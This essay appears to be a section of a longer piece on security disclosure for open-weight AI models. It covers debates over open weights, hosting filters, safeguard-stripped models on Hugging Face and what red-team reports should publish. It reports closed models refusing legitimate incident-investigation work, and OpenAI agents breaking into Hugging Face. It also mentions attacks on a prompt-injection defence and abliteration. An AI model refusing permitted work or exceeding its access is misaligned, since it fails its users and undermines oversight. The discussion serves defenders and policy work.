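*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed text on Microsoft's website, says that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams". The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also concede that developers cannot control weights once released and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse".

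The claim about discovery has good support. For example, outsiders used the published weights to expose weaknesses in SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. The claim about repair is true in a narrower sense, because each team can fix its own copy without waiting for the developer but cannot fix anyone else's.

Open models also helped defenders recently. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused some of the work because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News.

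The letter offers no measurements, and many of its signatories build, host or sell products based on open models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied on July 27. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

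Casper and colleagues take a position between these two. They credit DeepSeek R1's release with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the state of the art, but warn that open models spread irreversibly and that nobody can monitor them centrally. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also describes outside testing as a benefit of open weights, and tampering and rapid spread as distinct risks. The two sources are not independent, since several of the institute's staff worked with Casper.

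### Fixes that reach users

Filters in the hosting system can work fastest. A company that runs an open model for customers can use them to block a newly discovered attack for all of those customers, as the provider of a closed model can. The UK AI Security Institute notes that filters supplied with a model can also prevent accidents and stop misuse by unskilled users, although anyone running the model can switch them off.

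The developers of the Swiss model Apertus planned a filter to remove personal data from its output in response to deletion requests. Their policy, quoted in the forum thread *Apertus*, promises a file of hashes reflecting those requests. Software could hash parts of the model's output and remove any that match, so the file would not have to list the personal details openly. Swiss AI's page *Apertus 70B 2509* strongly advises users to download the filter every six months, but in July 2026 it still said that none was available.

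Such a file could itself leak data. If it contained ordinary hashes of seven-digit phone numbers, someone could hash all 10 million possibilities and see which matched. The filter also would not stop a person trying to extract the data, because that person would not install it.

Later versions of a model help people who upgrade. The UK AI Security Institute recommends withdrawing a harmful model from download sites, which slows its spread, and offering a safer replacement, which makes the harmful model obsolete sooner. An old model becomes less useful to hackers as better ones appear, but a home address inside it may stay sensitive for decades.

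*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models with weakened or missing safeguards on Hugging Face, only 1,916 of which (16.5%) carried the site's content warning. Hugging Face has also removed such models inconsistently. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

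Better training methods protect the next model. The UK AI Security Institute considers it especially important to filter harmful material out of the training data and to give auditors full access so they can test what the model could do after tampering. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with an API. Coordinated disclosure works normally during the API stage because the developer can still fix or withdraw the model before publishing its weights.

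### What to publish

Details of an attack on an open-weight model stay useful for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, whereas details of a software flaw become less dangerous as users install the fix. Ahmed and colleagues gave the companies whose services reproduced books 90 days before publishing. A similar delay can still give hosts of open-weight models time to add filters, but it cannot protect people from someone who already has the weights.

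**Measurements** are usually the safest thing to publish. Users can tell whether they are affected from a success rate, the number of attempts, the weights file's hash and a general description of the method, but other researchers may need more detail to check the result.

Publishing code makes a finding easier to check, but may also give attackers a working tool. A tester can often allow checking without providing that tool by publishing the scoring code with invented records and keeping the most effective attack inputs private. *Ablating Safety* (2026) prepared a package of code, sanitized data, redacted outputs and overall results, with hashes to identify the files, but did not distribute any weights.

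Releasing modified weights is harder to justify, because it saves attackers the work of making them and cannot be undone. For *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), the researcher released some altered models behind a gate that records who downloads them but does not limit access, and withheld others because of licence terms. The records might help trace misuse, but anyone who downloads the files can upload them elsewhere. Sharing the weights privately with a few named reviewers would let them check the work with less risk.

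**Extracted personal data** should stay private. A report can show the scale of a leak by giving the number and type of records recovered, and it can demonstrate the method with planted canaries without exposing a real person. Publishing hashes of short details is unsafe for the same reason as in the filter file. If the developer needs an example, the tester can send one securely or, for a fully open model, point to the document in the training data.

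Some outputs are illegal even to keep as evidence. Longpre and colleagues gave the example of child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, and found that few reporting systems warn testers about it. FLARE-AI has testers state at the start whether a report involves such material and, if it does, directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.
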